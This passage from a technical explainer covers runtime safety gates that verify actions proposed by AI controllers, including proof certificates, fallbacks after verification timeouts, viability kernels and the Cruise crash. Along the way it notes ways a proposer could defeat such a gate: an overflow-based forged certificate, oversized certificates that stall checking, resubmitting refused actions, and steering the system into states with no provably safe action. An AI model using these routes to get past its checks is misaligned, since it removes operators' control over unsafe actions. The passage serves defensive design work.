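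Sun later explained that he got the 512 programs by starting with 1,588 compiled files and removing those that put the verifier through essentially the same analysis, so they weren't a random sample of eBPF code. On the full set, Cai and colleagues found a similar acceptance rate, with 1,226 files loading and 362 still refused.

Most checks are far quicker than the three-second maximum. In Cai and colleagues' tests inside the kernel, 98.6 percent of certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds to check.

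The checker still has to be correct. When Cai and colleagues tried to prove this one correct, they found 13 bugs. For some steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the certificate stated. Another rule ignored overflow in computer arithmetic. In 8-bit signed arithmetic, 64 × 2 comes out as −128, and the team used this flaw to build a 13-step certificate that "proved" any program safe.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible. Keel loaded the same 1,226 files as the earlier system, so the bugs don't seem to explain that system's high acceptance rate. The team used two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, to develop Keel's own proofs, and relied on Lean to check them.

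### Oversized certificates and failed searches

Checking needs a budget as well, because a proposer could send a huge certificate to keep the gate busy. Keel sets time and memory limits proportional to the size of its input and rejects any certificate that would exceed them. None of the 1,891 certificates in its main test set exceeded them. But a limit proportional to size still lets a large certificate take a long time. If 8.4 megabytes takes three seconds, a gate with a tenth of a second could check only about 280 kilobytes at the same rate, and would have to refuse anything larger.

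Some proofs are too big to be practical. Cai and colleagues mention ExoBPF, an earlier attempt at proof-carrying eBPF, whose developers abandoned it after the proofs turned out to be very large. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) proposed a restricted certificate language designed for eBPF instead of general-purpose proofs.

Certificates also don't remove the cap on examined instructions, because the kernel still has to explore the program. Sun suggests the proposer could eventually summarize the states each part of the program can reach. The kernel would then confirm each summary in a single pass instead of working through every loop.

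The outside search sometimes fails too. Sun and Su's system still refused 109 of the 512 programs. A developer can rewrite a refused program and load it the next day, but a power grid has to run on some setting in the meantime.

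## What should the system do once an action is refused?

A machine keeps moving after its gate refuses a command. Suppose a self-driving car is doing 20 m/s, its sensors show 30 m of clear road ahead, and its gate refuses the next command because the proof search has timed out. If the car repeats its previous command, it reaches the end of the clear stretch in 1.5 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, within the clear stretch. The car needs a fallback that somebody proved safe before the timeout, because there may be no time for a second search.

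### Four possible fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to hold still. This is usually fine for a software agent that has drafted an email, because an unsent email does nothing. For a power grid, holding still means keeping the old settings while demand changes, and an aeroplane in flight can't do it because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

The system can also continue its last verified plan. This may look like holding still, since a grid could keep its old settings in either case, but a verified plan has a proof that covers what happens next. If the verifier proved at noon that the old settings were safe until 12:35, the gate can keep them at 12:05 without losing the guarantee, provided that demand and wind are still within the ranges in the proof. After 12:35, nothing guarantees that the same settings are safe.

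A backup controller, such as the one in ARIA's thesis, calculates new commands from the latest sensor readings, so it can correct for a gust of wind, which a fixed list of commands can't. But it only helps if it can still recover from the system's current state.

Asking a person takes seconds at best, so the system needs one of the other fallbacks while it waits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a swarm of aircraft that flies in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene.

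| Fallback | When it is safe | For the car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | The present state is safe and will stay safe | Only once it has stopped |
| Continue the last verified plan | The proof still covers the present state | Cruise as planned, then brake |
| Switch to a backup controller | The backup can recover from the present state | Brake, correcting for skids |
| Ask a person | Another fallback keeps the system safe meanwhile | Only once it has stopped |

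### Why a verified plan always exists

The argument for continuing the last verified plan is a short proof by induction. It starts from safe states that the system can stay in, such as being parked, for a car. Let K be a set of such states, with a controller that keeps the system inside K indefinitely. Control engineers call K a controlled invariant set.

A plan is verified from a state if the verifier has proved that following it from there keeps the system safe throughout and ends in K under every disturbance the world model allows. The verifier only has to check what happens until the system reaches K, which may take a few seconds, because K's own controller keeps the system safe after that.

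The gate always stores one verified plan. It adopts a new plan only if the verifier has finished proving it from the state in which it will take effect. If the search fails or times out, the gate follows the old plan. The proof then goes like this:

1. The gate starts with a verified plan.
2. Suppose it has a verified plan at some later step. It applies the first command, and the system moves to a new state. The proof allowed for every disturbance in the model, including the one that occurred, so the rest of the plan is verified from the new state.
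3. If the verifier has proved a new plan from that state, the gate may adopt it. Otherwise it keeps the rest of the old one. Either way, it has a verified plan.
4. If the plan runs out, the system is in K, and K's controller takes over.

The gate therefore has a verified plan at every step, and the system stays safe. Mehmood and colleagues prove a version of this theorem in which the plan is a list of commands and the last command repeats forever.

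The proof holds for any proposer and any number of timeouts. If every search after the first times out, the car follows its first plan to the end and parks. That is safe but not very useful, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about when the main controller keeps full control. This theorem requires that every command leaves a way to escape, that the planner always finds an escape plan if one exists, and that the check accepts every safe plan. A timeout breaks the last condition, so it can reduce the system's performance without making it unsafe.

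### The car, step by step

The car's plan is to cruise for n steps of 0.1 seconds and then brake until it stops. Each step covers 2 m, and braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car stops after

2n + 25 metres.

With 30 m clear, n can be at most 2. The car cruises for 4 m, brakes for 25 m and stops at 29 m. A third step would take it to 31 m.

As the car moves, its sensors see further, and the verifier looks for a new plan that uses the extra road. Since each search takes up to one step, the verifier has to start from a prediction of where the car will be when the search ends. Two timeouts in a row would go as follows:

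- At 0.0 s, the gate has a verified plan to cruise for two steps and then brake.
- At 0.1 s, the first search has timed out. The car cruises for another step, as planned.
- At 0.2 s, the second search has timed out too. The car has covered 4 m and starts to brake.
- At 0.3 s, the car is at 5.96 m and has slowed to 19.2 m/s. The third search has succeeded, so the gate adopts the new plan and the car speeds up again.

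The first timeout has no effect on the ride, and the passengers feel the second as a touch on the brakes.

Slower driving gives the verifier much more time. At 15 m/s, the car needs only about 14 m to stop, so it can cruise for ten steps before it has to brake. Slowing down by a quarter gives the verifier one second to find a new plan instead of a fifth of a second. If timeouts are common, a lower speed limit may help more than a faster computer.

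The proof relies on four assumptions, and the car has only 1 m to spare:

- The gate has a verified plan at the start. It shouldn't let the car pull away until the first search has succeeded.
- The model is correct. If the brakes deliver less than about 7.7 m/s², the car overruns the clear stretch.
- Disturbances stay within the bounds in the model. The car takes 2.7 seconds to stop, so the verifier must have allowed for anyone who could step into the road in that time.
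- The switch happens on time. Braking must begin within 0.05 seconds of the planned moment.

### Simplex and its descendants

Several control systems work roughly this way, but they differ in what engineers verify in advance and what the system checks while it runs.

| Design | Verified in advance | Checked while running | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup controller and the states it can recover from | Whether the next command keeps the system recoverable | The backup's command takes effect |
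| Black-Box Simplex | The logic that checks plans | The whole escape plan | The stored plan continues |
| gatekeeper | A backup controller that can stay in K | Normal control, then the backup's route to K | The last accepted plan continues |
| Fail-safe trajectories | How far the car can stray from a plan | The plan against every legal move by other road users | The previous plan continues |

The racing car described earlier used a version of Simplex. In Lui Sha's original 2001 design, engineers verify the backup controller, and a decision module chooses between it and the unverified main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to decide when to switch. One is to approximate the system with linear equations and calculate in advance an ellipsoid of states from which the backup can recover, so that the decision module only has to check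 how close the system is to the edge. The other is to predict what could happen if the main controller ran for one more control interval and the backup ran from then on. If any reachable state is unsafe, the backup takes over immediately.

Abdi and colleagues also order the computer's tasks so that a timeout needs no special handling. In each control cycle, the backup controller runs first and writes its command to the buffer that feeds the motors. The main controller runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the backup's command only after finding the main controller's command safe. If that check is late, the safe command is already in place. The backup itself could still run late, so a hardware timer, called a watchdog, restarts the whole computer if a backup task hasn't finished by its expected time. This works only if the computer restarts fast enough for the backup to meet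 its deadline on the second attempt.

#### Black-Box Simplex

A verified backup controller is hard to build for a system with complicated dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues' design doesn't need one. A second unverified controller writes an escape plan that begins with the main controller's next command, and the decision module checks the whole plan. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module uses the plan it stored earlier.

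In one simulated test, 12 robots on the edge of a circle had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The decision module rejected ten proposals and used stored plans instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other test used a detailed model of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. Neural networks trained for collision avoidance wrote the escape plans, and the first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. The table shows the smallest distance between any two aircraft when the decision module had to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart:

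| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These were single scenarios, and the team checked the aircraft plans by simulating them without disturbances such as wind. The checks might also be too slow for real flight. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, one processor could simulate 15 at less than four times real-time speed. The controllers made a new decision every two seconds, so a check could look only about seven seconds ahead. The system would stay safe, but it would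 often have to use stored plans.

#### gatekeeper

gatekeeper, from the University of Michigan, uses a known backup controller and varies the moment at which it takes over. As *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) defines it, a candidate plan follows the normal planner until a switch time and the backup controller from then on. gatekeeper looks for the latest switch time that it can verify. If it finds none, the robot keeps following the last plan that passed, which *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) gives as the reason that a drone always has a safe plan to track. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, describe the method as computationally efficient because it only has to simulate candidate plans forwards.

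*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two similar methods. Model predictive shielding checks only one switch time, the next update. A backup control barrier function changes each command as little as possible while keeping the backup's escape route open.

In the first test, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side. In the second test, a car drove along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and its backup was to move to an empty lane further over. Each figure is an average over five runs.

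| Method | Corridor: time under normal control | Corridor: reached the goal | Road: time under normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the corridor, the other two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket because they let it advance only while it could still retreat almost immediately. gatekeeper could verify plans that continued for several seconds before switching to the backup. Its search averaged about 11 milliseconds when it tried the switch times one after another, and 1.3 milliseconds when it tried them in parallel.

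However, when the switch time is late, using the backup early is dangerous. Suppose a car has a verified plan to cross a railway line and stop on the far side. If the gate responds to a timeout by braking at once, the car may stop on the tracks. The car needs to follow the verified plan and finish crossing before it brakes. ARIA's rule of switching to a backup controller when certification runs out of time is therefore safe only if somebody has proved the backup safe from the system's state at that moment.

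Kim and colleagues' pseudocode for gatekeeper sets the switch time to zero before each search, which does no harm if the search always finishes and the model is accurate. But if a deadline interrupted the search, the robot would switch to its backup immediately, even if only a later switch was safe. A programmer could easily miss this when adding a time limit, so the implementation should keep the old switch time until it has verified a new one.

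#### Fail-safe trajectories

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) applies the same idea to road traffic. The framework calculates everywhere other road users could legally go in the next few seconds. It then looks for an escape manoeuvre that avoids all those places, and uses a binary search to find the latest point at which the car can begin it. If another driver breaks a traffic rule, the framework no longer limits that driver's predicted positions to those the rule allows.

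If no new plan passes, the car follows the previous one, which it keeps in a redundant memory in case the computer fails. A rejected plan often passes soon afterwards, because new measurements rule out many actions that other drivers might have taken. The framework also chooses smooth escape manoeuvres, so that passengers hardly notice if the car begins one and then returns to its route.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues present a method that guarantees a car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules, though a driver who breaks the rules may still hit it. They tested the method on city scenes recorded in real traffic, and the car carried out only safe plans, even when its planner ignored other traffic. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) reported that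 the safety layer didn't make the car drive any worse in simulation.

### When may normal control resume?

A gate that verifies whole plans can return to normal control as soon as it has proved a new plan safe. Mehmood and colleagues call this return reverse switching. The proof makes a waiting period unnecessary for safety, but the designer might still add a short one for comfort, since a car that repeatedly brakes and speeds up would be unpleasant to ride in.

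A decision module that uses only the present state needs more care, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Engineers prevent this with a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must run before another takes over.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) works out a dwell time for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. A neural network normally steers, and a simple path-following controller takes over if the robot strays too far from the path or points too far away from it. The team simulated the simple controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, or about 1.2 million runs. In each run, they measured how long the robot took to return to within 10 cm of the path and stay there for 1.5 seconds.

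The longest time was 12.45 seconds for starting states inside the region where the backup could safely take over. The team made this the dwell time, so the network could take control again only after that time had passed and only if the robot was inside the safe region.

The safety system used up nearly all of the network's advantage in speed on a track with square corners:

| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
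|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Simple controller alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Network with the simple controller as backup | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

The robot moved at about half a metre per second, so it covered about 6 m during the dwell time. The straight sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 m long, so it probably spent most of each side waiting for the dwell time to end. On a gently curving track, the network almost never needed the backup, and the robot kept its full speed.

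The team suggests using an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches if the others are far enough apart. This would return control to the network sooner but needs closer monitoring.

The simulations also missed some bad cases. They predicted that the robot would stray at most 0.681 m once the backup took over. With a deliberately undertrained network, it strayed 0.936 m, because the track's sharp corners created situations the simulations hadn't covered. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit, but a dwell time taken from the same simulations could be too short for the same reason.

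In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) present a later design whose decision module can choose among several backup controllers, for example to recover faster. They do the slow reachability calculations before deployment, since these might miss their deadlines on a small computer. The remaining check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Even the worst case is less than a tenth of the control period, so timeouts should be rare.

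### Buffers and approvals for software agents

Software agents can usually stop safely, but not always in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent moving a customer database to a new server has switched off the old one, and the gate then refuses its next command because the proof search timed out. If the agent stops there, the customers have no service. As with the car, the gate should have verified a way back to a safe state before letting the agent switch off the old server.

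A transaction buffer makes changes easy to undo. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes one for agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls. The runtime holds each reversible change in memory, then either commits it or rolls it back. A gate could use such a buffer while its verifier works. The agent might edit 50 files in the buffer, and the runtime would commit the edits only if the verifier found a proof. After a timeout, the runtime would discard them, leaving the real files unchanged.

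Metere counts an action as reversible only if the runtime can restore the earlier state without outside help. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control. The same file edit can be reversible if it goes through the buffer and irreversible if it doesn't. The runtime therefore classifies a call by its route and doesn't have to predict its effect on the disk.

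A gate that uses a buffer must keep other programs from acting on buffered changes, because the runtime can't recall an invoice that another program has already emailed. The gate must also check for changes made by others before it commits, just as it would before using a late proof.

For irreversible actions, Metere's runtime requests approval. It logs the request, gets a decision from what Metere calls a broker (a person, a written policy or a remote service), carries out the action if the broker approves, and logs the result. If the operator hasn't set up a broker, the recommended default is to deny every request. If the broker is a person who doesn't answer within the time limit, the request is denied.

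The runtime varies its approval rules by how well somebody has examined the agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts, so that people don't get so many requests that they approve everything without reading it. If nobody has examined a skill, every irreversible action needs approval. If a trusted signer has declared what a skill may do, the runtime approves those actions automatically. This avoids many prompts, but the declaration relies on the signer's reputation, so it wouldn't satisfy a gate that requires a proof.

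If an operator lets people approve undecided actions, the gate's guarantee no longer covers those actions, because a person's approval isn't a proof. The log should list them separately.

### Robots that hold and retry

A robot arm above a table can often safely wait a few seconds. *AGM* (Achievement-Grounded Memory; Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a system for repetitive jobs, such as putting three cubes in a bin. After each grasp or placement, a verifier uses camera images and gripper readings to judge whether it succeeded, and the system goes on to the next step only after that. AGM judges what the robot has already done, so it isn't a safety gate, but it also has to handle missing verdicts.

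On the physical robot, parts of the verifier run on a separate computer, so a network fault can leave a query unanswered. AGM never treats a failed query as a yes or a no. It holds, waits for a cooldown period and tries again. To break deadlocks, a "stuck timeout" makes AGM stop waiting for a grasp check once the gripper has held an object for 2.7 seconds (80 control steps in simulation) without lifting it. The published results don't show how well this works, because the team discarded every physical trial in which a verifier service failed.

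When the verifier rejects a grasp, the robot tries again, and when it rejects a placement on a target, the robot goes back and picks the object up. But AGM moves on without confirmation after two rejections in a row at the target, or three for a grasp or at the bin. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation because it avoids a deadlock at the risk of a wrong count. A safety gate shouldn't copy this rule, since a proposer could get any action through by resubmitting it enough times.

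Waiting for confirmation helped most when the robot could correct its mistakes. In a simulated task where it placed the same cube on a target several times, it succeeded in every trial with AGM and in 32 percent of trials when it assumed every attempt had worked. When it dropped cubes into a bin, it succeeded in 84 percent of trials with AGM and 82 percent without it, because nearly every cube it released over the bin went in.

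A retry can also do damage. If the verifier wrongly rejects a cube that is already in the bin, the robot may add another, and it can't take the extra one out. AGM therefore accepts a drop into the bin unless the verifier rates failure as almost certain. Without this rule, success on the bin task fell from 84 to 74 percent.

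## Is a safe fallback always available?

A safe fallback is not always available, because the system may already be unable to recover when the fallback starts. Suppose the car from the previous section is doing 20 m/s and is 24 m from a wall across the whole road. It needs 25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the gate does, even if the gate denies by default and correctly refuses every command.

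### The viability kernel

The car hasn't touched the wall yet, so it still obeys a rule that only forbids hitting it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes obeying the rule now from being able to obey it for ever. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some allowed series of commands keeps the system out of failure for ever. It is also the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failures, so the set K in the earlier proof about verified plans always lies inside it. Without random disturbances, a system that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains.

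A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and is driving at speed v towards a wall d metres away is in the kernel if

v²/16 ≤ d.

It needs about 6 m at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s.

In robotics, the states outside the kernel are usually called inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama introduced the idea in *Inevitable collision states*, defining them as states from which the robot eventually hits a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever path it takes. They can be far from any obstacle. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If it can't avoid a crash once inside, every position in the cave is an inevitable collision state, and so is every position outside from which it can't avoid flying in. LaValle adds that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is an inevitable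 collision state.

A gate also has to have a fallback ready and start it in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the same manoeuvre would probably have failed if it had started a few seconds later.

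Suppose the obstacle 24 m ahead is a stopped lorry instead of a wall, and the next lane is empty. Braking still fails, but a car that can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² could swerve clear of the lorry within about 18 m. The car is in the viability kernel, but a gate whose only fallback is braking has no safe action. The set of states from which a known fallback works is usually smaller than the kernel. In the corridor test by Kim and colleagues, for example, two of the three methods missed a safe route that the third found.

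### Does doing nothing always work?

In some systems, doing nothing is a dangerous fallback, whether that means switching the controller off or repeating its last command. It is still an attractive option because it needs no planner.

If a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway enters a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km and keeps its wheels straight, it starts to leave its lane after about 1.4 seconds. Switching off the engine doesn't help, because the car still has to steer while it slows down, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind.

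A balancing robot has even less time. If its weight is 1 m above the pivot and it is leaning one degree when its motors stop, it will be leaning 20 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. Repeating the last motor command also fails, because balance depends on constant correction.

If a ventilator's specification says only "on timeout, do nothing," a programmer could make the machine either repeat its last settings or switch off. Repeating the last settings is often safe for a while, but switching off can kill a patient who can't breathe unaided.

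Software can also be in a state that is unsafe to leave alone, like the half-finished database migration described earlier. The agent can stop safely before it switches off the old server or after the new one is running, but not in between.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The same problem affects ARIA's example of a safety specification. Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that the AI controller harms somebody who would not have been harmed "if the AI did nothing". This comparison keeps accidents that would have happened anyway from counting against the controller, but it gives strange results when inaction is itself harmful.

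Suppose an AI system controls a ventilator and proposes a pressure that has a 5 percent chance of tearing the patient's lung. If doing "nothing" means that the machine stops and the patient dies, the patient would have been harmed anyway in every one of those cases. The probability that counts under the specification is therefore zero, and the gate admits the action. If "nothing" means that the nurse's last settings continue and the patient is fine, the probability is 5 percent and the gate refuses.

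Under the first reading, switching the ventilator off would pass as well, because nobody can be worse off than under inaction if inaction is what happens. Dalrymple also asks for a backup policy with strong guarantees of meeting the specification, and under this reading a backup that does nothing always meets it. A safe fallback then always exists, but only because the patient's death isn't harm under the specification.

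The rule can also forbid a rescue. Suppose a car must brake hard to avoid killing a child, and hard braking has a 1 percent chance of injuring a passenger who would be unharmed if the car carried on. If the rule limits the chance of added harm to 0.01 percent, the car may not brake. Saving the child doesn't offset the risk to the passenger, because the specification limits the harm the controller adds and gives no credit for harm it prevents.

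When the AI starts "doing nothing" also matters. If it had never been installed on the grid, engineers would be choosing the settings. If it stops today, after the engineers have moved to other jobs, there may be a blackout, and even a very bad setting can look harmless compared with that.

Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example of what a specification might require, and it suits a system that adds something optional to a process that already works. If people depend on the system, the designer should compare it with a named alternative, such as the nurse's settings or the control room's written procedure. The specification also needs a limit on total harm, because without one a fallback can meet the specification even if people die.

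### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco worsened a pedestrian's injuries by carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator as part of a longer report. The crash shows how a fallback can fail when it starts from a state its designers didn't expect, although no proof search timed out in this case.

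A human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi braked, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because a mismatch between its wheel speeds, which Exponent traced to the rear left wheel, triggered a separate safety response.

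Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and moving to the edge of the road according to the type of collision. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. It therefore treated the crash as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have counted as an acceptable place to stop, but a map error made the software look for another. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

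Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The software wrongly assumed this was the case, based on a poor estimate of the pedestrian's position made before the impact. A safe fallback did exist, since the car could have stayed where it was. Unlike the car on the motorway, it had already stopped, and staying still required much less information than moving.

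Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the industry's term for the state the Cruise robotaxi was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but doesn't necessarily minimise it. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it knows the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their help would have been justified, and suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

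Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as designed to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". These aims can conflict, because clearing the road reduces disruption but requires the car to move. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. The *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, notes that the recall covered 950 vehicles and that Cruise had since stopped operating.

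Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, there was only a 5 to 39 percent chance of seeing even one such collision in the just over five million miles its cars had driven. Ordinary driving is therefore a poor test of a fallback, and engineers have to create the rare situations in simulation or on a test track.

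### When the fallback carries a small risk

Most real fallbacks carry some risk, even when they start from a good state. A tyre may burst while the car brakes, or a local power station may fail to start. Random events like these also make it harder to say which states are safe.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) includes a state in the viability kernel only if some policy avoids failure forever with probability 1. Suppose every decision on the grid carries a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that no controller could prevent. At 288 decisions a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10 percent, and over unlimited time failure is certain, so the grid has no viable states under this definition. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) similarly proves that if the system starts outside the largest set of states it can stay in safely, no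 controller that chooses based only on the present state can guarantee safety for all time.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful definition, under which a state passes if some policy can keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1 percent, the grid passes for a day, when its risk is about 0.03 percent, but fails for a year. The choice of fallback can still matter a great deal in a state that fails this test, for example if the best available policy has a 0.2 percent chance of failure and the worst has a 50 percent chance.

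Small risks add up over many timeouts. If a gate makes N decisions, a share r of them time out, and each fallback causes harm with probability f, the expected number of harmful events is

N × r × f.

If a system makes a million decisions, 2 percent of them time out, and each fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the system uses its fallback 20,000 times and causes two harmful events on average. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. These harms can occur even if every action the gate approved had a perfect proof.

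The timeout rate therefore belongs in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A new proposer that doubles the timeout rate also doubles the expected harm from fallbacks, so timeouts are a safety problem as well as a performance problem. The safety case should specify a maximum timeout rate, and the operator should treat any higher rate as a safety incident.

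The calculation can still greatly underestimate the risk if searches tend to time out when the fallback is more dangerous. Suppose 1 percent of decisions are made during storms. During a storm, half of the searches time out and the fallback causes harm once in 200 uses. In calm weather, about 1.5 percent time out and the fallback causes harm once in 20,000 uses.

| | Decisions | Timeouts | Risk per fallback | Expected harmful events |
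|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 990,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Storm | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | about 26 |

Engineers should test the fallback from the states in which the gate timed out. An engineer who tested it at random times would measure an average risk of about 1 in 10,000 and predict two harmful events. The real figure is about 13 times as high, because a quarter of the timeouts happen during storms.

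### What can a designer do?

The most direct solution is to operate only where the system has a known fallback. A car can slow down before a blind bend, and a grid operator can keep spare power stations running before a storm. The predictive safety filters in *Physical AI* (2026) require a backup path for every command, like the verified plans described earlier. If a command has no backup path, they substitute the closest command that has one. Under uncertainty, the guarantee is probabilistic, and it holds only if the system started with a backup path.

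Always requiring a safe fallback restricts what the system can do, sometimes severely. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot among many people has so many possible inevitable collision states that it must stop and wait too often. They instead let the robot proceed if the estimated probability of a collision is acceptably low. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most methods of approximating inevitable collision states are either too cautious or don't provide a proper guarantee. Its own method achieves permanent safety in two special cases, but according to the paper, this isn't possible in general.

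A gate can also verify the fallback before it checks the proposed action. Like some of the Simplex systems described earlier, the filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) accepts an action only if a known backup policy can recover afterwards. A gate that works this way rejects good actions when it has no known way to recover from them, and it has less time for everything else. If the fallback's proof takes one minute of a five-minute limit, only four minutes remain to search for the action's proof. On the heavy-tailed curve described earlier, this would raise the timeout rate by about 12 percent, for example from 2 to 2.24 percent.

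Designers can sometimes make stopping safe where it wouldn't otherwise be. Railway air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a broken pipe stops the train. In a database migration, the old server can keep running until engineers have checked the new one, and the agent can then switch all the traffic at once. Customers don't notice if the gate refuses a command halfway through the copying. Running both servers takes extra equipment and time, and the agent has to copy across any changes that customers make in the meantime. Some actions, such as giving a drug, can't be made reversible. Stopping can also be dangerous even when the stopping mechanism works well, as when a train is on fire in a tunnel.

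#### Keeping several fallbacks

The car facing the lorry would have been safe if its gate could have made it swerve as well as brake. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that simulates a library of fallback policies in parallel and calculates the smallest safety margin for each over the next few seconds. Suppose braking would leave the car 1 m too far forward, a margin of −1 m, while swerving would leave a gap of 0.5 m. The library's margin is the larger of the two, 0.5 m, so the state counts as safe. The filter can therefore handle any state that at least one of its policies can handle.

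The filter then keeps the policies that leave the controller at least one allowed command and selects the policy that allows the widest range of commands. It changes the main controller's command as little as possible to fit within that range. In five simulation studies, including a motorway on which the road suddenly became slippery, the method had fewer failures than the alternatives tested. Its calculations took milliseconds on average.

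A larger library takes more work to build and check, and its policies may share a weakness. Braking and swerving both depend on the tyres, so ice can make both fail. The basic method also looks only a few seconds ahead, and a swerve that is safe for that long could still lead to a dead end. *Policy Library CBF* gives a longer guarantee only if the policies are certified backups that lead to a set of states where the system can stay safe indefinitely. Even this design needs a "contingency control" for when no policy in the library passes.

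#### Choosing the least bad option

If no fallback is proved safe, the system still has to do something. The car 24 m from the wall can't avoid hitting it, but braking as hard as possible cuts the impact speed from 20 m/s to 4 m/s, which removes 96 percent of the crash energy. A gate that treated braking and not braking as equally "unsafe" would ignore a difference that could save the passengers' lives.

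The designer should decide in advance how to rank such options, for instance by the worst injury each could cause or by the upper bound on its risk. An estimate without a guarantee may be good enough, because the gate has no proof to rely on anyway. Some roboticists aim for a weaker guarantee that they can still prove, namely that the robot will be at rest in any collision. This limits the damage the robot does, but a lorry could still hit the robot.

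No proof covers these choices, just as none covers actions that a person approves, so the log should list them separately. The gate should choose only from a list of emergency actions that engineers have approved, excluding whatever the proposer has just suggested. Otherwise, a proposer could get a refused action through by first steering the system into a state where no action is provably safe.

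## How much useful work does default-deny cost?

Default-deny costs useful work whenever the gate refuses a safe action. The loss may be a few seconds, if the proposer quickly finds another action that the verifier can prove safe, or it may be the whole task. An operator needs four figures to measure it:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Timeout rate | Actions still undecided at the deadline, divided by all proposed actions |
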